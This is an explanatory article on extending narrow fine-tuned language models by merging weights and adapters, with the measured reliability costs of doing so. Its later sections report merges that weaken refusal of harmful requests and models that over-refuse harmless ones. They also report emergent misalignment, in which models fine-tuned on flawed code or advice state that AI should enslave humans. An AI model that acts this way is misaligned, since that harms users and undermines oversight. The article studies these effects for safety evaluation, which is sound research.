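# Extending narrow fine-tuned AI systems to new cases without retraining

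## What it means to extend a narrow system without retraining

Many narrow AI systems start as general ones. A developer takes a base model, a large network already trained on broad data, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of one kind of work. Fine-tuning usually improves the model at that work. It also gives the developer good evidence of how well the model does that work, but very little of how well it does anything else.

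Suppose a telephone company has fine-tuned a model to answer questions about bills. The model explains charges, gives due dates and accounts for the difference between this month's total and last month's. Then customers begin to ask it for refunds. The vocabulary is much the same, but refunds have different rules (time limits, partial months, who may approve what), and a wrong answer costs money. Such errors have led to legal disputes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, among recent AI failures.

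The company could collect refund conversations and fine-tune again. It could also do no further training and build the new ability out of things that already exist:

- It could merge two models, combining the billing model's weights by arithmetic with those of a model that someone else fine-tuned on refunds.
- It could keep one base model and attach a refund adapter, a small set of added weights, switching adapters as the requests come in.
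- It could put the refund rules and past cases into a searchable store, so that the relevant passages reach the model together with the question.
- It could write instructions for handling a refund and supply them with the customer's message.
- It could chain separately built policies, a policy being a rule that maps what a system observes to its next action. One would check the customer's identity, another would work out the amount, and a third would issue the payment.

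Each of these extends the system without retraining because the developer combines existing components or data without updating any weights. The components themselves may have been trained earlier, as the refund adapter was. The company can also choose not to extend the system. It can limit the system to its repertoire, the cases that tests have shown it can handle, and pass refund requests to a person. The relevant measures are then coverage, the share of requests the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

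### Weights and adapters

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model keeps most of them in large matrices, each of which multiplies the list of numbers arriving from the layer before. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each new task produces another complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper arrangement (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). They freeze the base model, meaning that training leaves its weights untouched, and put the whole change for the new task into a separate term. Where the base model computes Wx from an input x, the adapted model computes

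(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The rank, r, is small and limits how many independent directions the change can take. A starts random and B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

GPT-3, the largest model on which Hu and colleagues tried the method, has layers 12,288 numbers wide, and a square matrix of that width holds 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights. At rank 4, A and B together hold 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304 weights, or one for every 1,536 in the original. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices in each layer, and the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models then need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes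 for a hundred full copies.

Because the change is a sum, it is also reversible. An operator can add BA into W before deployment, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and later subtract it and add another task's pair of matrices. If the operator keeps the adapters separate instead, a single server can hold many of them in memory and handle requests for different tasks at the same time, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines.

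Even with so small a term, Thinking Machines found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapters were on all the layers. It did worse once the dataset held more than the adapter had room for. Models with equal scores can still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. This matters for merging components, because merging operates on the weights and a test score may not reveal how they differ.

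### Why people avoid retraining

One reason to avoid retraining is its cost. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model, because the hardware must also hold gradients and other training records for every weight. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) presents merging, which involves no additional training, as a cheap alternative to full retraining. But cost is now a weaker reason, because training an adapter takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. A company that has refund examples and permission to use them can often afford to train on them.

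*Model Merging* (2026) points out that people who build on public fine-tuned models frequently have no access to the training data. They may want to combine a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese, but have no training examples from either. Licences can also prevent retraining. For instance, a firm may be allowed to consult a set of records but not to train on it.

Another round of fine-tuning on refunds may alter the answers about bills, so the company has to run new tests and also repeat its old ones to check that nothing has broken, which is called regression testing. Recombining existing components is appealing largely because of the hope that earlier test results will still hold for any component nobody has altered. Pan and colleagues don't assume this. They call for documentation and a retest of the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow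 changes, so the requirement applies to a new page of instructions as well as to new weights. One of their examples shows why: a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician acts on it, yet no component appears to have failed in isolation. The company can skip old tests only if it knows which parts the change doesn't affect.

### Three things "reliable" can mean

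According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. Even with all three, "the system is reliable" can mean quite different things.

A narrow system's reported performance is usually an average score on a test set. Suppose a telephone company's billing model answers 96% of test questions correctly. If disputed charges make up a twentieth of the test, it might get 99% right on ordinary questions and only 40% on disputes. An average also doesn't show whether a system succeeds consistently. Suppose two agents both average 80% on ten tasks. One always succeeds on the same eight and fails on the other two, while the other succeeds on every task four times in five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where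 p is the success rate over repeated runs, and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. The paper tested 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found low consistency throughout, with models often failing to repeat tasks they could solve. In the customer-service benchmark, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, an error that would also matter in telephone billing.

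A worst-case bound is a stronger claim. It sets a floor under performance, or a ceiling on harm, for every case in a stated range. The lowest score among the tested tasks is useful but does not establish such a bound, because an untested task may score lower. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for merged adapters because a model that can still do mathematics but no longer refuses unsafe requests is unacceptable, however high its average score. A bound requires an argument that holds for every case in the range. For example, if ordinary software blocks any automatic payment above 50 dollars, no single refund can cost the company more than 50 dollars, whatever the model does.

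A guarantee with conditions is a proven statement of the form "if these things hold, the system succeeds at least this often". *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives one such form for AI agents: if the starting state meets certain preconditions, the agent keeps to all its hard constraints for the whole session with probability at least p. If the preconditions fail, the guarantee doesn't apply. A component's interface states these preconditions, along with the conditions that hold after the component succeeds. The proven success rate can also be modest, as with one four-stage pipeline for which the paper's method certified a rate of at least 0.41.

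Averages and most guarantees depend on where the cases come from. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it now receives. The shift may be slight, as when customers write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues found that such rewording still hurt the performance of many models, although most of them coped well with faults in their tools. Refund requests are a bigger shift for a billing model, and a company that extends the model to handle them causes that shift deliberately. Composition, the use of several components on one task, can cause a shift that is harder to notice. When one component's output becomes another's input, the second may receive cases that its own tests never included, even if customers' requests stay the same.

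### The arithmetic of chains and combinations

If a job takes ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For a hundred steps, it is about 37%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same rule to calculate how long a chain of steps can be. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after about ln s / ln p steps. It falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and after about 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in a component can make much longer chains feasible.

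The rule assumes that steps succeed independently and at a constant rate, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues also tested language models in practice by giving them a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asking for a running sum, one word per turn. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, so past errors reduced accuracy beyond the effect of length alone. Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect of past errors. All of these models date from 2025 and the absolute numbers are out of date, but *Dependable Long-Horizon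 LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that call software tools. With the model and task held fixed, a call that strayed from the expected sequence was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would also stray.

Dependence between steps does not always make a chain less reliable. If each of the ten steps keeps its 99% success rate inside the chain, the chance that all ten succeed is between 90% and 99%, however the failures are related. It is 90% if no two steps ever fail on the same run, and 99% if all ten always fail together. But the 99% may come from testing each component alone, and the rate inside the chain may be lower.

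Shared failures do harm when one component is supposed to check another. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to a second. When both agents were copies of the same model, they both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. If each copy failed on 10% of missions, both would fail on 1% if their failures were independent, but on about 9.5% with this much overlap. The result comes from a preprint and from one fairly small model, so the exact figure may not carry over to other systems. It is still reason enough not to multiply the failure rates of a writer and a reviewer to estimate how often both will fail when they run on the same model.

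Twenty components form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples to test. Order matters in a chain because each component works on the previous one's output. Adding weights together ignores order, which cuts the counts to 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Each pair still needs two measurements, since Tang and colleagues warn that a safety adapter may harm a mathematics adapter more than the mathematics adapter harms it. They also warn that three adapters can conflict even when every pair looks safe, so passing every pair test does not show that the triples are safe. How often this happens remains unknown, because their numbers come from a simulator and pilot runs.

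One test per combination is also not enough. A system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row, so a developer who wants 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99% needs 299 straight passes. Testing all 6,840 ordered triples of 20 components this way would take just over two million runs, and a twenty-first component would add 1,140 triples.

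Users will therefore encounter combinations that nobody has tested, and any claim about those must rest on what the developer knows about the parts and how they fit together. Three questions apply to every method of extension: what it recombines, what anyone already knew about the parts' reliability (and in which sense of "reliable"), and how much of that remains true of the whole.

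## Adding fine-tuned weights together

The telephone company's first option was to merge its billing model with a refund model that someone else had fine-tuned. Most merging methods build on a recipe that Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues set out in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). The developer subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, position by position. The result is the task vector, a list of every change that fine-tuning made. The developer then adds up the task vectors for the abilities wanted, multiplies the sum by a scale λ, and adds the result to the base:

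θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Here θ stands for a full set of weights and τ for a task vector. Adding a single task vector with scale λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. With several task vectors, the best scale isn't known in advance, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it by trying values on held-out examples. The method therefore needs no training, but it does need some test cases from each task.

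Suppose a model has only two weights, with base values (5, 5). Fine-tuning on bills moves them to (7, 8), so the billing vector is (2, 3). Fine-tuning on refunds moves them to (7, 4), so the refund vector is (2, −1). Both vectors raise the first weight by 2, but they change the second in opposite directions. Their sum is (4, 2). With λ = ½, the merged model is (7, 6). Its first weight is the same as in both fine-tuned models, but its second is 6, which neither model learned. With λ = 1, the merged model is (9, 7), and the first weight also differs from the 7 that both models learned, because the sum counts their shared change twice.

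A real merge does this at billions of positions. The merged model may behave much like the models it combines, but its weights are new, so the company can't assume that any earlier test result still applies.

In the first experiments, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, separately on eight recognition tasks, including traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. Merging two of the fine-tuned models kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned a language model on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little change in the model's general language ability.

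It's not obvious why this should work, since a network's output isn't a simple sum of its weights. Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors from different tasks were nearly perpendicular and speculated that this kept interference low. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) identifies a stricter requirement, weight disentanglement, which perpendicular vectors can still fail to meet. Roughly, different directions in weight space have to control different tasks, so that moving along one direction doesn't affect the other tasks.

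### Conflicting changes and the shared base

Several later methods address conflicts like the one over the second weight. The best known, TIES, first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and discards those whose sign differs from the total's. Finally, it averages what is left. In the toy example (with no trimming), the changes to the second weight are +3 and −1, so TIES discards the −1. The merged update is (2, 3) and the merged model is (7, 8), which is identical to the billing model. This removes the conflict, but also everything specific to refunds. In a real model, TIES keeps each specialist's changes at some weights and discards them at others.

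DARE, another common method, randomly drops a share of each task vector's entries and scales up the rest to compensate. It relies on fine-tuning changes being redundant, so that a fraction of them can have about the same effect as all of them.

All these methods assume that the weight at a given position has the same role in every model. Networks trained from different starting points can break this assumption even if they have the same architecture. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged but moves its weights to different positions. Averaging two networks with differently ordered units therefore mixes unrelated weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this problem because they share the base's ordering and their weights haven't moved far from it. Averaging also depends on all the weights along a straight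 line between two models working about as well as the models themselves, which is often the case when they share a base.

### Merging models of mixed origin

One laboratory trained all eight CLIP specialists in the same way. A company searching a public hub for a refund model will find models from many developers with different aims. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merging under those conditions in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four base models of 3 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3, and collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. The versions' purposes ranged from medicine and finance to Italian and the removal of refusals. They merged random subsets of two to twelve of each model's versions, using six methods, and scored the results on sixteen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

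The table shows the share of merges that beat the base model and, after the slash, the average change in accuracy. TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting are newer methods that rework the main directions of the combined update instead of adjusting individual weights.

| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% / −0.02 | 100% / +0.74 | 100% / +1.02 |
| TIES | 78% / +0.11 | 87% / +0.18 | 75% / +0.13 |
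| Model Stock | 53% / +0.02 | 82% / +0.09 | 100% / +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | 22% / −1.41 | 8% / −2.04 | 0% / −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33% / −0.47 | 12% / −1.97 | 0% / −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23% / −4.52 | 63% / −0.37 | 100% / +1.07 |

Hitit and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the methods, is the only one that reliably brings gains. They attribute the late success of the last row to the task arithmetic in it. The gains are small, about one point, and the last column includes only one merge per base model. Still, they came from combining fine-tuned versions that were typically worse than their base model, with only a quarter beating it. Merges of four or more versions also beat the best single version on average in three of the four families. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had one unusually strong version that no merge beat.

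Hitit and colleagues' version of task arithmetic averaged the task vectors, dividing their sum by their number. Without the division, accuracy fell quickly as the scale rose. This is partly because their task vectors, like those of Ilharco and colleagues, were nearly perpendicular. If twelve vectors have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, their average goes only one twelfth of the way along each of them, and its length is 1/√12, or 29%, of a single vector's. Averaging therefore keeps the merged model close to the base model. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved it much further and did worse.

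So averaging is safe largely because it changes little. That helps a developer who wants a slightly better general model more than one who needs refunds handled correctly, because a twelfth of a refund vector may not carry much of the refund skill. The sixteen tests measured general ability, so they can't show how much of that skill remains. In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics models with three medical ones, and the result did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models alone. Models for clearly separate subjects therefore seem to combine without much interference, but the experiment compared merges only with other merges, so it doesn't show how much of any one specialist's skill survived.

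A more basic problem with public adapters is that many don't fit the base model at all. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) sampled 80 adapters from a public hub's search results for two popular base models and applied two checks. One compares the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the base in use. The other measures the total size of the weight change and rejects adapters that change almost nothing. Six adapters (7.5%) passed. Eighteen didn't load, and 41 of those that did had a different base, often an earlier version of the right one. Many of these adapters may work well on their own base. The 7.5% measures how often an adapter found by searching for a model's name is fit to merge.

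Merging an adapter trained on the wrong base model can greatly reduce accuracy without any obvious sign. Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters that had passed screening, for mathematics, code, general language and medicine, into Llama 3.1 8B. They then added a fifth that was listed as suitable for Llama 3.1 but whose configuration file gave Llama 3 as its base. It loaded without errors, and on ten short prompts its outputs differed from the base model's no more than those of legitimate adapters did. Yet adding it cut accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, from 61.5% to 38.1%. Comparing the base model in the listing with the one in the configuration file would have revealed the mismatch.

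When Aharon and colleagues added the four good adapters together at full strength, scores also fell, by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.5 brought GSM8K back to 70.5%, within a standard error of the unmerged model's 70.7%. HumanEval recovered only partly, to 56.1% compared with the unmerged model's 62.8%, a gap larger than the standard error of about four points.

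Even the GSM8K result is less impressive than it looks. None of the four adapters alone improved the GSM8K score beyond noise, and the coding adapter made the model slightly worse at HumanEval. An automatic search for the best scales found that subtracting half of the mathematics adapter worked better for GSM8K than adding any of it. The merge at half strength mostly preserved the base model's existing abilities and had little new skill to add.

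### Combinations that no component learned

A model needs both billing and refund skills to help a customer who disputes a charge and wants part of it back. A merged model might pass a test of each skill and still get this case wrong. Song and Zheng therefore advise developers to test merged models on new combinations of abilities as well as on each ability alone. *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (Tam, Kant and colleagues, 2024) compares how well merging methods handle such combinations, using one shared set of experiments in image classification, image generation and language. It also records how much computation each method needs and what data it requires. Earlier papers had each tested their own method in a different setting, often with different assumptions about the data available, so their scores were hard to compare.

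Ilharco and colleagues had already tried one kind of new combination, which they called a task analogy. Suppose a developer has photographs of dogs, photographs of lions and sketches of dogs, but no sketches of lions. The developer makes a task vector from each of the three available sets and computes

τ(sketched lion) = τ(sketched dog) + τ(photographed lion) − τ(photographed dog).

Adding the result to the base raised accuracy on the missing category by 3.4 percentage points on average, about as much as collecting and labelling a hundred examples would. The same method was also tested on product reviews, using labelled Amazon reviews and unlabelled text from both Amazon and Yelp to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive. With a small model, accuracy rose from 88.6% for the Amazon specialist to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for training directly on labelled Yelp reviews. With a large model,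 the gain over the Amazon specialist was only 0.1 points.

These are modest but real extensions to cases that no component had seen, and the review experiment required extra fine-tuning on the unlabelled text. The analogies also recombine a subject and a style within a single judgement, whereas a disputed refund involves several steps that depend on one another. Evidence on chained reasoning with adapters has to be considered separately.

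### When a merge collapses

Merging sometimes destroys an ability that all the merged models share. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged two public specialists built on Qwen2.5-7B, one for mathematics and one for code. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the mathematics model scored 84.4% and the code model 81.8%. Their merge by task arithmetic scored 22.0%. A merge by TIES scored 67.2%, still about fifteen points below the code model.

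Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, measured how common such failures are. They drew 25 random groups of eight adapters from a public collection for Mistral-7B and merged each group. They defined each task's loss as the fall in score relative to that task's specialist. The worst loss exceeded 30% in about two thirds of the groups, and there was only one group in which every task score stayed within 10% of its specialist's.

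They also fine-tuned eight models of various sizes on each of the eight tasks of GLUE, an older set of language tests, and merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each model. Average losses for most methods were between about 13% and 35%, but losses varied widely between tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, simple averaging reduced accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but reduced accuracy at recognising duplicate questions from 88.0% to 63.2%. Accuracy on duplicate questions was exactly 63.2% under all five methods that Cao and colleagues tried, which suggests that the merged models were giving one answer to almost every question.

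In statistical tests, losses depended strongly on which tasks were merged and hardly at all on the merging method. Cao and colleagues then looked for what makes tasks incompatible. They found that the losses correlated with how differently the specialists represent their inputs internally, in the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. If two specialists encode the same sentence in very different ways, a model halfway between them may encode it in a way that suits neither. Measures of conflict between the weights, including how often two task vectors have opposite signs, had almost no correlation with the losses.

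Cao and colleagues also state a theorem that if the specialists' internal representations lie up to a distance Δ apart in a space of d dimensions, no merge by weighted averaging can bring the distortion below Δ²·d/(2(d + 1)), which is about Δ²/2 for large d. This limit doesn't seem to hold for every merge, at least if distortion means the squared distance to the furthest specialist, because the midpoint between two specialists is Δ/2 from each, which gives only Δ²/4. The formula matches the worst arrangement, in which many specialists all lie equally far from one another. It supports the idea that some sets of models have no good average, but a developer can't use it to predict the loss from merging a particular pair.

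Training specialists for too long can also make their merges worse, even as the specialists themselves improve. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned models for 2 to 2,048 steps and merged specialists trained for the same number of steps. On eight image tasks, going from 256 steps to 2,048 raised the specialists' average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but merges by task arithmetic, TIES or DARE became about three points worse. On seven language tasks, the specialists gained 3.7 points, while merges by these methods lost at least 2.4. Longer training didn't hurt merges made by simple averaging, but they scored lower overall. It hurt merges of adapters even more.

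Horoi and colleagues trace this to memorisation. Late in training, a model mostly learns a small number of difficult or odd examples, and the weight changes that store them conflict with those of other specialist models. After merging, the model forgets most of those hard examples and keeps the easy ones. Developers naturally upload the version with the best test score to public hubs, but another version often merges better.

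A merge can also undo a restriction that one component was meant to impose. In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B, one on medical text and one on following instructions, and merged them in varying proportions. As the medical adapter's share rose, the model began to show its reasoning again, despite the instruction adapter and a prompt that explicitly told it to give only its final answer. The evidence is weaker than the paper's headline figure of a three- to fifteenfold increase suggests, because that figure compares the two adapters used alone, not a mixture. Zou also detected reasoning by searching for phrases such as "step by step", which he acknowledges may have appeared in the training text. The mechanism is still plausible. Visible reasoning is harmless, but a merge could similarly weaken other learned restrictions, such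 as a refusal to answer dangerous questions.

### Predicting failures and training for merging

A developer who could tell in advance which merges will fail would avoid much of this trouble. Lee and colleagues calculate a warning score from the weights alone, in a few minutes on an ordinary processor. At each weight they take the variance of the task vectors' entries, which measures how much the specialists disagree. In the toy example both entries for the first weight are 2, so the variance is 0. For the second weight they are 3 and −1, whose mean is 1 and whose variance is 4. The average over the two weights, I, is 2. The score is

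c√(I/K),

where K is the number of specialists and c is the strength at which the developer applies their average. With K = 2 and c = 1 the toy merge scores 1. The formula comes from treating the disagreement as random noise, of which averaging removes a part.

Lee and colleagues computed the score for 22 merges from four model families. Seven of these merges were destructive, meaning that the merged model performed well below the base model. A threshold on the score flagged five of the seven and none of the 15 harmless merges. They then fixed the threshold and predicted the outcomes of 14 further merges before testing them, and 12 predictions were right. The second experiment is more convincing because they could no longer adjust anything to fit the results. One of the correct predictions involved a Japanese model and a biomedical model. Further training at a higher learning rate had improved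 each model in its own field but pushed the pair over the threshold, which fits what Horoi and colleagues found about specialists trained for too long.

This success seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found measures of weight conflict useless. Both teams found that opposite signs are a poor warning, and in Lee and colleagues' data more sign conflict even went with less damage. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues' score depends on the size of the vectors, while the four measures that Cao and colleagues tested are all ratios or angles. Multiplying both toy vectors by ten makes the score ten times larger but doesn't change the share of opposite signs or the angle between the vectors. The two teams were also predicting different things. Cao and colleagues count the loss of a third of a specialist's skill as heavy, but Lee and colleagues call a merge destructive only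 if it falls below the base model. A low score is therefore a reason to expect that the merge won't wreck the model, but not that the refund skill will survive.

PRISM, the repair that Lee and colleagues propose, has a similar limit. It averages the task vectors and then shrinks the result, setting to zero every change that is small compared with the disagreement in its layer. For all five merges above the threshold, PRISM kept scores within measurement noise of the base model, while plain averaging fell at least 14.4 points short. In the mathematics and code merge, it brought the GSM8K score back up to 81.4%. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the repaired model scored 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist and 41.4% for the code specialist. PRISM repaired the merge by moving it back towards the base model, and most of the advanced mathematics ability was lost in the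 process.

Predictions for adapters are at an earlier stage, and Tang and colleagues still rely on a simulator and pilot runs for theirs. Song and Zheng add that a predictor that works for one merging method may not work for another, so a developer has to choose one that suits the method.

The other approach is to make components that are easier to merge. Horoi and colleagues recommend stopping the fine-tuning early, at a different point for each task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* reports better merges from fine-tuning a linearised model, a simplified version whose output changes in proportion to its weights. HiP-LoRA, a way of training adapters with merging in mind, cut the share of failed merges under TIES from 38% to 4.5%, which is still too high to skip testing.

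All of these methods act during fine-tuning, so a company that trains its own billing and refund adapters has to adopt one before training them. If it has downloaded a finished refund adapter without its training data, it can still check the base version, estimate the risk of collapse and choose a cautious scale. It then has to test the merged model on bills, refunds and requests that involve both, much as it would test a newly trained model.

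## Whether refusal behaviour survives a merge

Tests of billing and refund skills would not show whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests. Developers usually teach refusal after pretraining, along with following instructions, so refusal depends on the weight changes made at that stage. A merge can weaken refusal if it averages the model with others that don't refuse, which shrinks those changes, or if it adds a task vector that pushes some of the same weights in the opposite direction.

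A specialist may also have lost some of its refusals before a merge. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of harmless mathematics problems. The model's share of harmful answers on one set of harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 27.8%. Its task vector includes this loss of refusal as well as the mathematical skill, and a merge may pass on both.

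Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* and found that they passed on misalignment together with expertise. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, credit them with a stronger result, that a merge can be unsafe even when all its components are safe. In their own summary, Hammoud and colleagues claim only that misalignment spreads.

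Roy and colleagues' figures also fit inheritance. They merged an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B with a safety-trained version and two specialists. The instruction-tuned model gave toxic outputs 18.4% of the time, the safety version 6.1%, and the specialists 25.8% and 24.1%. The rate was 22.7% after merging by plain averaging and 21.9% after merging by task arithmetic. Both rates are lower than either specialist's but higher than the four models' average of 18.6%, so most of the safety version's influence was lost.

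Narrow fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside its task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced similar effects with bad medical advice, and found that a single rank-1 adapter was enough. Hammoud and colleagues' result makes it plausible that a merge would pass on such effects. But their paper predates this discovery, and Roy and colleagues' measures of toxicity and general alignment would not distinguish these effects from other problems.

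### A merge in which refusal prevailed

Merging doesn't always weaken refusal. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) describe merges in which refusal survived but a different safety skill was largely destroyed. They fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. One was trained on about 9,000 examples to rate medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, and the other on almost 262,000 examples to refuse harmful requests, including ones worded to get past safeguards.

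They then merged the two versions at equal weight by four methods: plain averaging, TIES, DARE combined with TIES, and SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line. The two versions were so close together that SLERP amounted to plain averaging.

| Model | Harm level rated correctly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
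| Rating specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merged model kept most of the refusal specialist's refusals but lost any usable ability to rate harm. Random guessing among four levels would get about a quarter right, so the merged models probably often gave no valid rating, perhaps because they refused instead. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the starting model. A company that checked only whether a merged model refuses harmful requests would miss both problems.

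The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so their overall directions did not conflict. But in every layer the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the rating vector. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that this difference in length decided the outcome.

A model with two weights shows how averaging could favour refusal over a rating skill. Suppose fine-tuning for rating changes the weights by (0.3, 0.3), and fine-tuning for refusal changes them by (1.2, −1.2). The two changes are perpendicular, and the refusal change is four times as long. Their average is (0.75, −0.45). The second weight therefore falls by 0.45, although fine-tuning for rating raised it by 0.3. Fine-tuning for refusal lowered it by 1.2, so the merge moves it in the right direction for refusal, but by less. The merged model is about 0.87 from each specialist, which is about half the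 length of the refusal change but about twice the length of the rating change.

TIES increases the imbalance. At the second weight the changes add up to −0.9, so TIES discards the +0.3 and keeps the full −1.2. If the refusal vector had been (0.3, −0.3), the two changes at that weight would have cancelled out. In the real models, TIES kept the refusal vector's sign at 73.5% of the weights where the two vectors had opposite signs.

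The size of the refusal vector can't be the whole explanation, though. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples, which produced about one-fortieth as many large weight changes, and repeated the merges. Plain averaging now gave 10.5% correct ratings, slightly fewer than before, while refusals fell to 58.8%. Only DARE with TIES recovered some of the rating skill, with 20.0% correct, and its refusals dropped to 29.2%. The new refusal specialist was also weaker on its own, at 77.0%, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the vector's size from that of the skill's strength. Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the original vectors to equal length before merging. Applying the rating vector alone at half strength would be another useful control, since that might be enough to break the rating skill.

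They also looked at the models' attention heads, the units that control which parts of a text affect one another. Each merge kept 49% to 65% of the heads that the rating specialist needed but still lost the skill, so the presence of the right heads does not show that they work. These results all come from one pair of specialists built on a model with a billion weights. With other training data, the refusal vector might be the shorter one, and the same arithmetic would then work against refusal.

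### Blending a model with its base

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, studied a gentler kind of merge. They mixed an instruction-tuned model with the pretrained base model that it came from:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_instruct.

They did this to restore calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, instruction tuning had raised the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B from 0.02 to 0.53. An even mix halved the error and answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, more than either the base model (42.4%) or the instruction-tuned one (39.8%). A developer could therefore have good reasons to make such a merge.

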